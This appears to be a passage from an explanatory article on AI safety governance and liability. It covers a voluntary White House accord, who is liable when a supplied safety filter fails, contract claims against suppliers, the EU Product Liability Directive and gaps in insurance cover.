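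Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The accord commits the companies to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November assessments as supporting this commitment. The accord is voluntary, like the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty under the accord itself.

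### Who is liable if the component fails

Illinois's SB 315 places its duties on the developer, regardless of who made the part that failed. The EU code and the accord do the same for companies that sign them. In November 2026, California likewise sued a developer, OpenAI, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety after the Hugging Face incident and others.

Whether a developer can recover its losses from the supplier depends mainly on their contract. If the supplier guarantees a miss rate of at most 2% at a given threshold and the filter misses 10% of the agreed test items, the developer has a fairly clear claim. The claim is much weaker if the developer changed the threshold or sent the filter text in a language the guarantee doesn't cover. If the contract promises only "industry-leading protection", a court has little to measure.

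People outside the contract can seek compensation in other ways. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the product's maker. If a defective component made the product defective, they can also claim against the component's maker, provided the component was integrated with the product maker's consent. The harm must be of a kind the directive covers, such as physical injury or damage to private property. If a wrong benchmark score led a developer to delay a release, the developer would suffer only a business loss, which the directive doesn't cover.

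Insurance could pay for some failures, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks. Until governments decide, a developer should check whether its own policy and the supplier's both cover a failed safety component. A small supplier without insurance may be legally liable for far more than it can pay.
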